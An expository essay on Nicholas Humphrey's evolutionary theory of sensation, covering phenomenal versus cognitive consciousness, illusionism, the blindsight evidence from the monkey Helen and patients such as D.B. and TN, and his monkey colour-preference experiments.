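# Nicholas Humphrey's theory of sensation: private responses, the ipsundrum and phenomenal feel

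## The problem of phenomenal feel and Humphrey's approach to it

Nicholas Humphrey is an English psychologist who has spent most of his career asking why sensations feel like anything. He holds that sensations evolved from things that animals did, small bodily reactions to light, touch or chemicals, and that these reactions later moved inside the brain, where they became felt experiences such as the sting of a bee or the blue of the sky. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists who study consciousness often use the same word for different things, so it helps to define a few terms first.

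### Phenomenal and cognitive consciousness

Cognitive consciousness is introspective access to one's own mental states. Someone who believes it will rain, and can notice and report that belief, is conscious of it in this sense. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 311*), Humphrey traces the idea to John Locke, who defined consciousness as the perception of what passes in one's own mind. This definition covers memories, intentions and beliefs as well as pains and tastes.

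Phenomenal consciousness, which Humphrey also calls sentience, is the felt quality that some of these states have. Philosophers call the felt qualities themselves qualia: the redness of red, the painfulness of pain. Humphrey (2017), in *The invention of consciousness*, marks the boundary with everyday cases. No special feel goes with the thought that today is Thursday, or with remembering where one put one's hat. The salt taste of an anchovy does have a feel, and Humphrey thinks that a human sensation without one would not be the same state at all. (He means sensations as people have them now. In the evolutionary story that he tells in the same paper, the earliest sensations felt like nothing.)

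Humphrey holds that qualia belong only to sensations. He first writes that they occur "perhaps exclusively" there, but drops the "perhaps" a sentence later. Some philosophers would keep the qualification. Galen Strawson argues that understanding a sentence has an experiential character beyond the sound of the words and any images they call up. If he is right, a theory of sensation covers only part of phenomenal feel.

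Humphrey sees no deep mystery in cognitive consciousness. He compares it to an aircraft cockpit, where instruments bring together information on speed, fuel and course, and a pilot uses it to decide what to do. An electronic autopilot can do the pilot's job, combining the information, choosing a path and even reporting its reasons to the ground. Ordinary engineering can therefore produce a central forum for decisions, and a brain could have evolved one. Humphrey wants the reader to notice that nothing in the comparison requires the instruments to feel like anything to the autopilot.

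Humphrey uses the terms differently from Ned Block, the American philosopher who made the contrast between phenomenal consciousness and "access consciousness" standard. Block allows that a state might have a felt quality even if the subject cannot use it in reasoning or report it. Part of his evidence is that people who see a grid of letters for a fraction of a second insist that they saw them all, though they can name only a few. Humphrey told Rutt that he finds the idea incoherent, since a feeling that no subject could detect would matter to nobody. He holds that phenomenal states are a subset of the states open to introspection, so an animal could have access to its states without feeling any of them.

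Because the dependence runs only one way, Humphrey can attribute cognitive consciousness to many more animals than phenomenal consciousness. In a 2026 interview, *Our search for beauty is what makes us human*, he credits frogs, snakes and probably bumblebees with cognitive consciousness, but confines phenomenal consciousness chiefly, perhaps only, to mammals and birds. He goes further in *Observation is all we have*, a February 2026 interview in New Philosopher, where he doubts that newborn babies have phenomenal experience, arguing that their cortex is not yet working. As stated, that premise is too strong, since recordings from infants during heel-prick blood tests show activity in the cortex. But the remark shows how far he is willing to rely on his theory in deciding who has phenomenal experience.

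### The hard problem

Suppose that neuroscientists traced every step between salt touching a person's tongue and her saying "salty". They would have explained what she did, but not obviously why the experience felt like anything to her. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers named the problem of explaining why experiences feel like anything the hard problem of consciousness. He wanted to distinguish it from questions about how the brain discriminates stimuli, directs attention or produces speech, which are difficult but which scientists know how to approach.

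The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad states the problem in a form that suits evolutionary theories. In *Pondering “consciousness”*, Harnad (2025) asks how and why animals feel the things they detect and react to, when detecting and reacting might have been enough. He separates this from the problem of other minds, which is finding out which species feel and what they feel. Researchers can study other minds only through observable signs, such as what an animal can detect and how it responds. Someone could become quite sure that bats feel pain and still have no idea how a bat's neurons produce it.

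Part of the difficulty is believing that the brain, about three pounds of what Prospect's *The mystery of consciousness* calls "jellified fats, proteins and sugars", could be identical with the taste of beer. Philosophers call the distance between the physical description and the description of the experience the explanatory gap. The British philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that the brain is the wrong kind of thing to give rise to consciousness, and that humans will never understand how it does so.

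Phenomenal feel is also difficult to explain in evolutionary terms. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that, as far as anybody knows, conscious minds could do everything they do just as well without consciousness. If so, felt qualities never affected any animal's survival, and natural selection could not have favoured the genes behind them. Humphrey thinks that Fodor looked for the wrong sort of benefit, a practical skill, when the benefit might lie in how an animal values its own existence. Humphrey still has to explain what changed in the brain when sensations acquired their feel, and why the change was beneficial.

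Humphrey's approach is distinctive in treating the apparent mystery of sensations as part of what needs explaining. People find their sensations astonishing and conclude that no physical thing could produce them. He suggested to Rutt that, in human beings at least, consciousness has come to have the function of making people believe that they stand outside nature. If that is correct, McGinn's feeling that the brain is the wrong kind of thing to produce consciousness is itself a product of evolution and a poor guide to what brains can do. A critic can reply that explaining why people believe in a gap between the brain and felt qualities does not close that gap. The strength of this reply depends on whether felt qualities exist in the first place.

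### Realism and illusionism

The British philosopher Keith Frankish set out the possible views in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), which gave illusionism its present name. The paper starts with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Faced with an apparent case, one person might accept the power and revise physics to make room for it. Another might accept that something in the performer's head moved the object, but trace the effect to a known force such as electromagnetism. A sceptic would conclude that nobody moved anything by thought, and would look for the trick.

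Frankish sorts theories of consciousness in the same way:

| Position | Do experiences have felt qualities? | What the theorist then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Radical realism | Yes, and present science cannot explain them | Extend or revise science |
| Conservative realism | Yes, and they are physical | Explain them with cognitive science as it is, or nearly |
| Illusionism | No, they only seem to | Explain the seeming |

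Dualists, who hold that mind is something more than matter, are radical realists. Most theories that treat the mind as physical are forms of conservative realism. Illusionists replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem, so vividly, to have phenomenal properties when they have none.

Illusionists agree that people have toothaches, and that a brain state registers the damage, seizes their attention and makes them groan. They deny only that this state also has a simple, private quality of painfulness that introspection detects. According to Frankish, introspection gets a partial and distorted view of a complicated physical state and represents it as having such a quality. This representation must not itself be phenomenally conscious, or illusionists would be relying on the felt quality they are trying to explain away.

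Many people reply that pain leaves no room for an illusion, because if something seems to hurt then it hurts. That is true if "seems" already means "feels", but Frankish uses it to mean that the brain represents its own state in a certain way and the person is disposed to judge and speak accordingly. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether seeming can be explained without mentioning feeling. Illusionists have to show that it can, and their opponents think this is obviously impossible.

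Frankish also distinguishes his own view, which he calls strong illusionism, from weak illusionism. Weak illusionists say that painfulness is real and physical, and that introspection is wrong only in presenting it as indescribable, private or beyond science. Frankish doubts that this middle position is stable. He thinks that once weak illusionists have removed everything problematic from painfulness, they will find it hard to say what is left beyond a physical property that introspection mistakes for a felt one.

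Humphrey's 2017 paper uses a coarser division, into realists and illusionists only. His realists are people such as the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who conclude from consciousness that the physical description of the universe is incomplete. This leaves out conservative realists, who include most physicalists, and makes Humphrey himself harder to classify. He calls Nagel's sort of realism lazy and inelegant and hopes to solve the hard problem within standard physics, a hope that illusionists and conservative realists share. Based on Humphrey's 2011 book, Frankish counted him among the illusionists, but Humphrey has since backed away from the word.

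### Humphrey and the growth of the theory

Humphrey, born in London in 1943, came to the study of consciousness through experiments on vision. His supervisor at Cambridge, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey named Helen, and in 1966 Humphrey began working with her. Over seven years Helen recovered a good deal of useful sight, and Weiskrantz went on to study the human counterpart, blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they report not seeing. Humphrey then tested which colours monkeys prefer to look at, and in 1971 he spent three months at Dian Fossey's gorilla camp in Rwanda. He came away convinced that apes need their large brains mainly to deal with one another, and that introspection helps because an animal that can observe its own mind can use it as a model for guessing at others. In 1987 he joined the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the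 best-known defender of an illusionist view of consciousness, at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He is now an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics. Avvenire's *Neuroscienze* (2026), a newspaper article published that August, announced that he would receive the Dennett Prize in Rome on 3 September.

Humphrey's central claim, that sensation is a kind of action that has become internal, dates from *A History of the Mind* (1992). He recast it for philosophers in "How to Solve the Mind-Body Problem" (2000), arguing that if a sensation is identical with a brain process, the two must be the same kind of thing, much as the two sides of an equation in physics must have the same units. A brain process can't be the same kind of thing as a quality, but it might be the same kind of thing as an action. *Seeing Red* (2006), which grew out of lectures at Harvard, focused on the experience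 of seeing red and argued that sensations last as they do because activity circulates in the brain.

*Soul Dust* (2011) introduced the term "ipsundrum". Humphrey had already named a wooden object the Gregundrum, after its maker, the psychologist Richard Gregory. It looks ungainly from most angles, but from one viewpoint it looks like a solid triangle that could not exist. Humphrey proposed that the brain makes something comparable for itself, and called it the ipsundrum, from the Latin for "self". In 2016 he suggested "phenomenal surrealism" as a better label than "illusionism". "The Invention of Consciousness" began as a 2015 lecture in Turin and appeared in the journal *Topoi*, online in 2017 and in a printed issue dated 2020. Its title plays on two senses of "invention", a useful device and a made-up story, and Humphrey thinks consciousness is both.

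The fullest statement of the theory is *Sentience: The Invention of Consciousness*, published in Britain in 2022 and in the United States in 2023. In it Humphrey sets out the theory, recounts how he arrived at it, and argues that sentience is recent and rare. He still argues this in *Phenomenal consciousness*, a paper for a Royal Society journal. There Humphrey (2025) holds that phenomenal properties arrived long after animals had evolved cognitive access to their own mental states, and he takes blindsight as a model of how most animals see. His interviews with Rutt, New Philosopher and the Institute of Art and Ideas cover much of the same ground more informally. An essay on the soul followed in spring 2026. RealClearBooks' *The Invention of the Soul* (2026) carries its opening, about a blind monk in an Anatole France novel who baptises a colony of penguins.

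Over more than thirty years, Humphrey's evolutionary mechanism has changed less than his vocabulary, and it is still largely conjectural. He described it to Rutt as a just-so story, meant to prove that small steps could lead from a wriggle to a felt quality, and granted that nobody has yet observed the brain states it requires. Closer To Truth's *Humphrey's mental representations and brain attractors* paraphrases his image of the final step, in which the brain produces something like an internal text and interprets it as being about phenomenal properties.

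### The theory in outline

Humphrey proposes that early animals responded to stimulation at the body surface with evaluative movements, wriggles of acceptance or rejection, which he calls sentition. Part of the brain began to use copies of the commands for these movements (efference copies) to represent what the stimulation meant for the animal. These representations were the first sensations, though they did not yet feel like anything. When the outward movements became a nuisance, natural selection redirected the commands from the body surface to the brain's map of the body, a step Humphrey calls privatization. This closed a feedback loop in which activity could circulate, stretch each sensation over a "thick moment" of time, and settle into a stable pattern, or attractor. Natural selection then refined one such attractor into the ipsundrum, which the animal interprets as a sensation with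 inexplicable qualities. Humphrey argues that selection favoured the ipsundrum because animals with such sensations come to value their own existence.

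## Sensation and perception, and the evidence of blindsight

Humphrey's theory is about sensation only, so much depends on how he separates it from perception. As Humphrey defines them, both are representations, ideas that the brain generates, and they differ in what they are about. Perception represents facts about the outside world, for example that the apple is red or that the rock is hard. Sensation represents what is happening to the subject at its own sense organs, along with the subject's evaluation of it. Someone looking at a red apple has both at once. She perceives that the apple is red, and she has a sensation of red light arriving at her eyes and stirring her up. (Humphrey's experiments on the colours that monkeys prefer are part of his reason for thinking that red light does stir animals up.)

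Sensation and perception can vary separately. At dusk the light reaching a person's eyes changes a great deal, yet she still sees an apple as red.

Humphrey, like the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, thinks that the senses produce sensation and perception side by side, and that perception does not have to pass through sensation. Many psychologists instead use "sensation" for the raw early stage from which the brain builds a perception. The disagreement can be tested, because if the brain built perceptions out of sensations, anyone who lost visual sensation would lose visual perception too.

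Sensation without perception is easy to produce. Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that as an undergraduate he stood in a bucket of saline while his supervisor held electrodes to his eye, to show that a person can experience light when no light is present. Someone who knows what the electrodes are doing still has the experience, so it does not depend on mistakenly perceiving a flash in the room.

Perception without sensation is harder to believe, because seeing an apple seems to require a visual experience of it. Humphrey's evidence for it begins with the monkey Helen.

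### Helen

In mammals, signals from the eye follow two main routes into the brain. The older route runs to the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that fish, frogs and reptiles use for seeing. The newer one runs to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Weiskrantz's surgery destroyed almost all of V1 in Helen, a rhesus monkey, but left the older route intact. When Humphrey first met her a year later, she seemed completely blind. This puzzled him because frogs see well enough without a visual cortex.

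While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey sat and played with Helen, and gave her a treat whenever she tried to engage with him by sight. Within a few hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand, and within a week she was reaching out to touch a small flashing light. By the end of their seven years together (eight, according to his 1974 paper), she could run around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts from the floor. New Scientist put her on its cover in 1972 as "a blind monkey that sees everything".

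Humphrey did not believe the headline, and his 1974 paper, *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, concluded that Helen had permanently lost "focal vision" but kept "ambient vision". Focal vision lets an animal inspect a thing and work out what it is, while ambient vision guides it around the things in its surroundings. According to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*, a later study of another macaque, Helen could not recognise faces or food. This is compatible with her finding the peanuts if she could tell by sight that something small lay on the floor but not what it was. She also never became sure of herself, and when something upset or frightened her, she stumbled about as if she were in the dark again.

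Helen is weaker evidence for perception without sensation than she first appears. She could no longer recognise food by sight, which counts as perception in Humphrey's sense, so she had lost a good part of her perception along with V1. Her lapses of confidence made Humphrey suspect that she did not believe she could see, but an animal with poor but conscious eyesight might lose confidence in the same way, and Helen could not tell anyone which was true of her. When Humphrey explained to Rutt how he knew that she had no visual sensations, he cited what researchers later learned from people with the same kind of brain damage.

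### D.B. and the human patients

The first of these people was D.B., who lost sight in half his visual field when surgeons removed a growth affecting the visual cortex on one side of his brain. He insisted that he saw nothing in that half. Weiskrantz asked him, despite his protests, to guess what he would be seeing if he could see.

In the first test a light flashed somewhere in the blind half and D.B. moved his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the true positions only weakly. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, a review of the field, reports that when he pointed with a finger instead, his reaches matched the positions closely, especially for larger targets. Weiskrantz then had him choose between two possibilities, such as an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line. He chose correctly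 well above chance, and did better with bigger stimuli. The results astonished D.B., who did not regard his guesses as seeing. Weiskrantz called the ability blindsight.

Scientific American's *Blindsight* describes later tests in which Trevethan and colleagues varied the contrast of the patterns they showed D.B. He detected patterns with a contrast as low as 6 per cent in his blind field, but needed 12 per cent in his sighted field. He found the task hard work on the sighted side and effortless on the blind side, because there he was "just guessing".

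Researchers have since found that patients can respond to colours, simple shapes and the direction of movement. Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* reports that patients struggle with large shapes and very fine detail, and do best with stripes about as coarse as those of a venetian blind seen from 1.5 to 4.5 metres.

### The inference from blindsight

Humphrey's reasoning from these cases has three premises and a conclusion:

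1. D.B. answers correctly about objects in his blind field far more often than luck would allow, so he perceives them.
2. He sincerely denies having any visual experience of them.
3. If he had visual sensations of them, he would notice and say so.
4. Therefore he perceives the objects without having visual sensations of them.

Humphrey extends this conclusion to animals. Helen had similar damage and abilities, so he concludes there was nothing it was like for her to see. A frog catches ants using the same evolutionarily old visual pathway that Helen still had, so there is probably nothing it is like for the frog to see either.

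Critics attacked the first premise early. Light from a target can scatter inside the eye and fall on parts of the retina that feed the intact cortex. In 1983 a group of sceptics showed that scattered light alone could support good performance. Even people with normal vision could do well when the target fell on the natural blind spot, the patch of each retina with no receptors. Critics also worried that patients' injuries had spared small parts of V1. Brain imaging has since answered this worry for some patients, but it remains reasonable for others. *Conscious vision in blindness*, a 2024 case report, describes a patient who consciously sees moving things, but not stationary ones, across a large part of the blind area. The most likely cause is surviving tissue in V1.

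Surgeons can remove V1 more cleanly from monkeys, but monkeys cannot report that they experience nothing. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig worked around this in 1995 by testing monkeys that lacked V1 on one side of the brain and so appeared blind in the opposite half of the visual field. When the monkeys had to touch the place where a light had appeared, they did so accurately even in the blind half. The experimenters then taught them a second task in the good half, in which they had to touch the light if there was one and a separate "blank" panel if there was not. When the experimenters occasionally presented a light in the blind half, the monkeys touched the blank panel, although they had located such lights accurately in the first task.

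This is the closest an animal has come to D.B.'s denial, and it supports Humphrey's reading of Helen better than her nervousness does. It also shows that researchers can get some evidence from animals that cannot speak. But the monkeys had only two options, so one that felt something faint or peculiar, unlike the bright lights of its training, might also have chosen "blank" as the nearer match. Nobody has a comparable result for frogs, for which Humphrey relies on anatomy.

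### Whether blindsight is weak conscious sight

The second and third premises face a more serious challenge. A person can deny seeing something because she had no experience of it, or because the experience was too weak for her to commit to having seen it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how a cautious person could produce the whole pattern of blindsight.

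Suppose that on each trial a person's visual system produces a number measuring the evidence that a stimulus is present. The number varies around 0 on blank trials and around *d′* (her sensitivity) when there is a stimulus, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. When asked "Did you see anything?", she says yes only if the number exceeds a threshold *k*, called her criterion. If *d′* = 1 and *k* = 2.3, she says yes on about 10 per cent of the trials with a stimulus and 1 per cent of the blank ones. Now suppose the experimenter shows her two displays, only one of which contains the stimulus, and makes her choose between them. She picks the display that produced the larger number, so her criterion plays no part. Her chance of being right is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or 76 per cent. The same weak signal therefore leads her to deny seeing the stimulus nine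 times in ten and to "guess" correctly three times in four.

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that this is roughly what happens in blindsight. In his view, the patients have conscious vision that is severely degraded and different in quality from ordinary sight, but they do not acknowledge it because their criteria for reporting that they see something are so strict. Strict criteria are common when a task is hard. Cognitive Wonderland's *Blinded by Blindsight*, a blog post defending this reading, compares a blindsight patient with ordinary people doing a difficult discrimination and finds the patient only slightly more cautious. One patient is limited evidence, but the comparison makes the caution less puzzling.

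Finer measures of awareness can also change the results. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing*, tested a patient called G.R. and reproduced the usual blindsight findings in two experiments. In a third, they replaced the choice between "seen" and "not seen" with finer grades of awareness, and G.R.'s ability then looked like poor conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found something similar with S.L., a woman who had lost all of her left V1. She judged orientation, colour, contrast and motion in her blind field, and whether her vision counted as unconscious or degraded depended on the measure of awareness used.

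Defenders of unconscious perception reply that these scales pick up awareness of the wrong kind. Researchers distinguish type 1 blindsight, in which the patient reports no awareness at all, from type 2, in which she feels that something happened but does not see it. Perhaps a patient who ticks "weak impression" has only a hunch of this second kind. (The same patient can have both types. G.Y., who lost much of V1 on one side in childhood, usually becomes aware of things in his blind field if they are high in contrast and moving fast.) Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from S.L. herself. In *Lights from the Dark*, a 2017 study, she said that something had appeared but experienced none of its features. She reported the same faint feeling whether the stripes in front of her were still or moving, but movement let her judge their orientation, so she can hardly have based those judgments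 on the feeling.

Macpherson (2015), a philosopher at Glasgow, discusses whether the conscious state in type 2 blindsight is a visual experience. She also points out that if all blindsight turned out to be type 2, one of the main sources of evidence for unconscious perception would disappear. Even a faint feeling located in the visual field would be awkward for Humphrey, because he takes sensations to be representations of what is happening at the sense organs, and "something is arriving there" is such a representation, however minimal.

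If the strict-criterion theory is right, the *d′* calculated from a patient's yes-or-no answers, which corrects for caution, should equal the *d′* from forced choices. Paul Azzopardi and Cowey tested this with G.Y. in 1997 and found that he was more sensitive to stationary patterns in the forced-choice test. People with normal vision, tested near the limit of their ability, showed no such difference. Phillips replies that a criterion that is unstable as well as strict would add noise to every yes-or-no judgement but not to forced choices. If the criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, a true *d′* of 1 would look like about 0.7 in the yes-or-no test. This reply works mathematically, but it needs the further assumption that the patients' criteria are unstable, and more so for some stimuli than for others.

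The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips in 2021. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that awareness in blindsight falls well below what the patient's visual sensitivity would lead one to expect. They add that a strict criterion may be a threshold in the perceptual system that determines what a person experiences, rather than mere reluctance to report seeing something.

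Discover describes an experiment on G.Y. that supports the relative claim. The experimenters showed him bars in both halves of his visual field and dimmed those on the good side until the task was equally hard on each. He was right about 75 per cent of the time on both sides. He consciously perceived only the dimmed bars on the good side, and his brain responded much more strongly to them, across the occipital, parietal and frontal lobes. Because his accuracy was the same on both sides, it cannot explain these differences. Phillips can still say that G.Y. applies a stricter criterion on the blind side, but he would then need to explain why a change of criterion should involve so much of the cortex.

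On this evidence, the relative claim looks well supported, but the absolute claim that these patients have no visual sensation at all does not. Humphrey needs the absolute claim for his argument about frogs.

### TN and the evidence from 2025

*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, published in December 2025, makes it look harder to establish that blindsight is perception with no sensation at all. All eight patients in the study reported at least some conscious vision, or some non-visual sensation, when stimuli appeared in the blind field. Four did so often. One could "sense there was movement", and another was confident about colour but not shape. The other four did so on fewer than 10 per cent of trials, and sometimes only because their eyes had moved and brought the stimulus into the sighted field. Trials from this second group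 are the best place to look for perception without sensation.

Humphrey has meanwhile changed his own account because of a patient called TN, who had two strokes at the age of 52 that destroyed V1 on both sides of his brain. Young (2025), in *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision*, reports that a researcher examining TN smiled and noticed that TN smiled back. Three years later, as somebody guided him down a corridor, he moved as if to avoid a collision, and in follow-up tests he avoided obstacles well. The neuropsychologist Beatrice de Gelder invited Humphrey to examine him, and they tested him with coloured tulips, books and Lego blocks. Asked to reach for a red block, TN said it was impossible because he could not see any blocks. Asked again, he looked down, said "it's here" and picked it up in one movement. He repeatedly identified red things, but he could not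 pick out green ones and had trouble with blue.

Unlike D.B., TN seems to know what he perceives, and comments on it without prompting. Humphrey attributes the difference to the damage. Most blindsight patients have one good half-field, and he suggests that its vivid vision masks whatever they could notice in the other. TN has no good half-field, and neither did Helen, so Humphrey went back to his old films of her and found moments when she seemed to hesitate between options. In one, she stops at an obstacle, leans left, leans right and then goes left. In another, she prepares to reach for a peanut slightly too far away, then holds back. He now thinks that Helen may have been cognitively conscious of what she saw while seeing it felt like nothing. He also cites experiments by Takashi Isa's group in which monkeys with blindsight used working memory and learned associations.

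Helen's hesitation is weak evidence of consciousness of any kind, since simple control systems can also waver between two options. TN's case is a bigger problem. In his 2025 paper, Humphrey reports that TN said he had no visual sensations anywhere in his visual field. Yet in *On the bright side of blindsight*, which Humphrey wrote with de Gelder and Alan Pegna, TN reports full awareness of the colour of objects. According to Young, he sometimes studied an object for up to a minute before saying that the colour suddenly "pierced" his eye, and the three researchers believed that he was responding to colour as he had before he went blind. His description sounds much more like having a sensation of red than like knowing, without feeling, that a block is red. Humphrey could say that TN was using the only words he had. But *On the bright side of blindsight* concludes that neither type of blindsight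 fits TN, which makes him a poor model for an animal with perception and no sensation.

### The quarrel with Ned Block

If Ned Block is right that a state can be felt without being open to introspection, the third premise may fail even for a patient who reports perfectly. D.B. might have visual sensations in his blind field that he cannot notice, though Block does not claim that he does. If this is possible, a patient's sincere denial establishes only what he has access to.

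In a 1995 paper, Block also used blindsight to argue for the opposite separation, access without phenomenal consciousness. He imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X in front of him pops into his head without any visual experience. In one of the published commentaries on the paper, *Blocking out the distinction between sensation and perception* (1995), Humphrey complained that Block's notion of phenomenal consciousness "catches too much in its net" and should exclude every state that has no sensory component. He also disputed Block's account of Helen.

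In Humphrey's 2025 paper, Helen knows what she sees but feels nothing, much like Block's imaginary patient. So Humphrey and Block now agree that access can occur without feeling, but they disagree about whether feeling can occur without access. Humphrey has not always described Block's position on this fairly. He told Rutt that Block took sensations to be inaccessible, which is a much stronger claim than that they might sometimes be inaccessible.

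Humphrey's objection that an undetected feeling would matter to nobody does not quite prove that there could be no such feeling. His definition of sensation gives him a better argument. He defines a sensation as something that a subject represents to itself, so a representation that no subject ever reads is not a sensation. His view that felt sensations evolved because they were useful also supports this conclusion. Humphrey's definition protects the third premise from Block's objection, but Block can accept it and still ask whether everything that feels like something to a creature is a sensation in this sense.

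### What would survive if blindsight were weak sight

If Phillips is right and D.B. had faint, strange visual sensations all along, Humphrey's distinction between sensation and perception would still hold, because it rests on what each represents. Perception would still represent the apple's colour, and sensation the arrival of red light at one's eyes. His account of how bodily responses became sensations would also be unaffected, since no step in it requires a person to see without sensation.

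If every well-studied blindsight patient had some sensation, Humphrey would lose the evidence that made him ask what sensations are for. He began to wonder because perception seemed to manage without them, but it might turn out to need a little sensation after all. He would also have to be careful with the fact that D.B.'s guesses did not feel like his own, which Humphrey treats as a sign that sensation gives people their sense of self. Very poor conscious vision might also leave a person feeling that he was only guessing.

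The argument about other animals would be weakened most. In *Sentience*, Humphrey takes blindsight as a sign that felt sensations may require a structure like the visual cortex. If people without V1 still have weak visual sensations, V1 is not necessary, and the frog's lack of it is little evidence that the frog has no visual sensations.

Humphrey could answer that the weak sensations depend on other parts of the patients' cortex, which a frog does not have. Some evidence supports this. Signals can travel from a relay in the thalamus, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to V5, a cortical area that processes motion, without passing through V1. In 2010 Michael Schmid and colleagues silenced this relay in monkeys without a working V1, and the monkeys' blindsight disappeared. Other experiments have found that the midbrain route matters as well. But if blindsight relies partly on cortex, it is a doubtful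 guide to an animal that sees with its midbrain alone. Humphrey's comparison between Helen and the frog is then weaker, even if D.B. felt nothing.

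## Sensation as a response the animal makes

Blindsight bears on whether perception can happen without sensation. Humphrey's answer to a separate question, how animals come to have sensations, is the oldest part of his theory.

Humphrey thinks that an animal reacts to a stimulus, and that the sensation is its reading of that reaction. What a person feels as a pain in her hand is therefore a representation of something she is doing about her hand. Most people instead think that nerves carry a signal inwards from light or pressure, and that a picture of the stimulus then appears in the brain for the subject to inspect.

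Humphrey starts from Thomas Reid's observation that the phrase "I feel a pain" is misleading. In "I see a tree", the tree is separate from the seeing, but feeling a pain, Reid wrote, is nothing more than being pained. Humphrey (2000) thinks "being pained" is still too passive and replaces it with "paining". He calls the activity "sentition", a word he meant as a counterpart to "volition" and "cognition", and he admits that it has not caught on.

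### Reading the command to withdraw

Humphrey usually uses salt and red light as examples, but a harmful touch makes the steps easier to follow. A small soft-bodied animal in an ancient sea brushes its left side against something that stings. Receptors in the skin fire, and a cluster of nerve cells sends a command to contract hard at that spot. Natural selection has shaped the command, because animals that pulled away from stings outlived those that did not. So far this is only a reflex, and Humphrey sees no reason to think the animal is aware of anything.

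Later its descendants lead more complicated lives, and they benefit from keeping track of what is affecting them, for example so that they can decide whether to go on feeding in the same place. They need an internal representation of the sting, and the command to withdraw already contains the information for it. In *The Privatization of Sensation*, Humphrey (2000) writes that analysing the signals from the skin all over again would be "to miss a trick". The command specifies where the sting is (the muscles on the left side), what kind of event it is (one that calls for contraction, whereas food would call for spreading out), how bad it is (the force of the contraction) and when it is happening (the command lasts as long as the contact does).

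A second group of cells that receives a copy of the command can therefore treat the event as something bad happening to me, here, now. These cells "read" the command only in the sense that they use it as information about what prompted it. The signal from the skin would not be enough, because it carries the place and strength of the contact but no evaluation of it. That evaluation is made when the nervous system selects a response. The animal cannot tell from the copy whether it has met an anemone or a jellyfish, and Humphrey thinks that perception evolved as a second channel to answer questions of that kind.

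If an animal knows a stimulus only through its own response, two stimuli that prompt the same response must feel the same. This is awkward for the theory because people can distinguish a great many shades of red, and it is hard to believe that each once prompted its own movement. Responses can vary smoothly in force, direction and timing, though, so a few basic movements could encode more shades than their number suggests. Humphrey could also assign the finest discriminations to perception, but he would then have to explain why the shades seem to differ in how they feel, as well as in what we learn from them about the surface we are looking at.

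### Feeling without moving

One objection is that people who cannot respond still feel. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare to test whether the drug dulled the mind. He stayed conscious throughout and later described what he had felt. Some surgical patients have reported severe pain during operations in which the anaesthetic failed but a muscle relaxant kept them still.

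None of the commentators Humphrey answered in 2000 raised the problem of paralysis, but his paper contains the beginnings of a reply. Humphrey writes there that sensory responses, at least in human beings today, need not result in any visible behaviour. The subject reads the command for the response, and curare acts after the command has gone out, at the junction between nerve and muscle. Humphrey's theory requires only the command, which gives it an advantage over William James's 1884 theory that an emotion such as fear is the perception of one's own bodily changes.

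The theory also fits the opposite case. Someone with a severed spinal cord may pull her foot away from a pinprick and feel nothing, because the spinal cord below the injury issues the command and no copy of it reaches her brain. Feeling therefore requires something that reads the response, as well as the response itself.

Damage to the motor cortex can leave a person unable to use a hand in which she still feels touch, so the commands behind sensations cannot be the ordinary commands for moving the hand. Humphrey has to suppose a separate set, descended from the wriggles of early animals, that evolution has redirected to stay inside the brain. No case of paralysis could count against them. To test the idea, neuroscientists would have to find these commands and show that sensation disappears when the commands are absent.

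Pain asymbolia is harder for the theory to explain. People with this rare condition, which usually follows damage to the insula, feel a pinprick as pain and can say where it is, but do not mind it. They may not pull away, and some laugh. If pain is the reading of a command to reject a stimulus, it is strange that pain survives when every sign of rejection has gone. Humphrey could say that the ancient command is still issued, and that these patients have lost only the distress and avoidance that evolution later added to it. This is consistent with his theory, but it means that a sensation can contain a negative evaluation that does not affect how the person feels about it.

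### Monkeys and coloured light

Humphrey had evidence that sensations carry an evaluation long before he had the theory. In *Colour and Brightness Preferences in Monkeys* (1971), he described a way to measure what monkeys like to look at. A monkey sat in a dark chamber with a screen at one end. When it pressed a button, one of two stimuli appeared for as long as it held the button down, and the next press brought up the other. The monkey could therefore keep looking at a stimulus it liked, or let go and press again to replace one it disliked.

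When shown plain fields of coloured light, the monkeys typically spent three or four times as long on blue as on red. Their order of preference followed the spectrum: blue, green, yellow, orange, red. When Humphrey paired each colour with white, the monkeys found red and orange strongly unpleasant, and blue and green mildly attractive.

In the fuller report, *'Interest' and 'pleasure'*, Humphrey (1972) separated two reasons why monkeys look at something. Interest depended mainly on how much information a picture or film contained, and faded quickly if nothing changed. Pleasure or displeasure depended on qualities such as colour and brightness, and stayed steady. When the two conflicted, as with a film shown in red, interest outweighed displeasure. The division anticipates the one between perception and sensation. Monkeys soon learn all they can about the world from a still picture, while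 red light goes on having the same effect on them.

Humphrey and Graham Keeble later measured the effect of colour on restlessness. In *Effects of red light and loud noise* (1978), monkeys could move through a tunnel between two chambers with walls lit from behind by projectors. The experimenters matched the red and blue light for brightness, which also affects monkeys' preferences, and timed each stay with sensors in the tunnel floor. The monkeys moved on sooner in red light. Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that a monkey confined to a red room became seriously upset, with its hair on end, and calmed down in a blue one.

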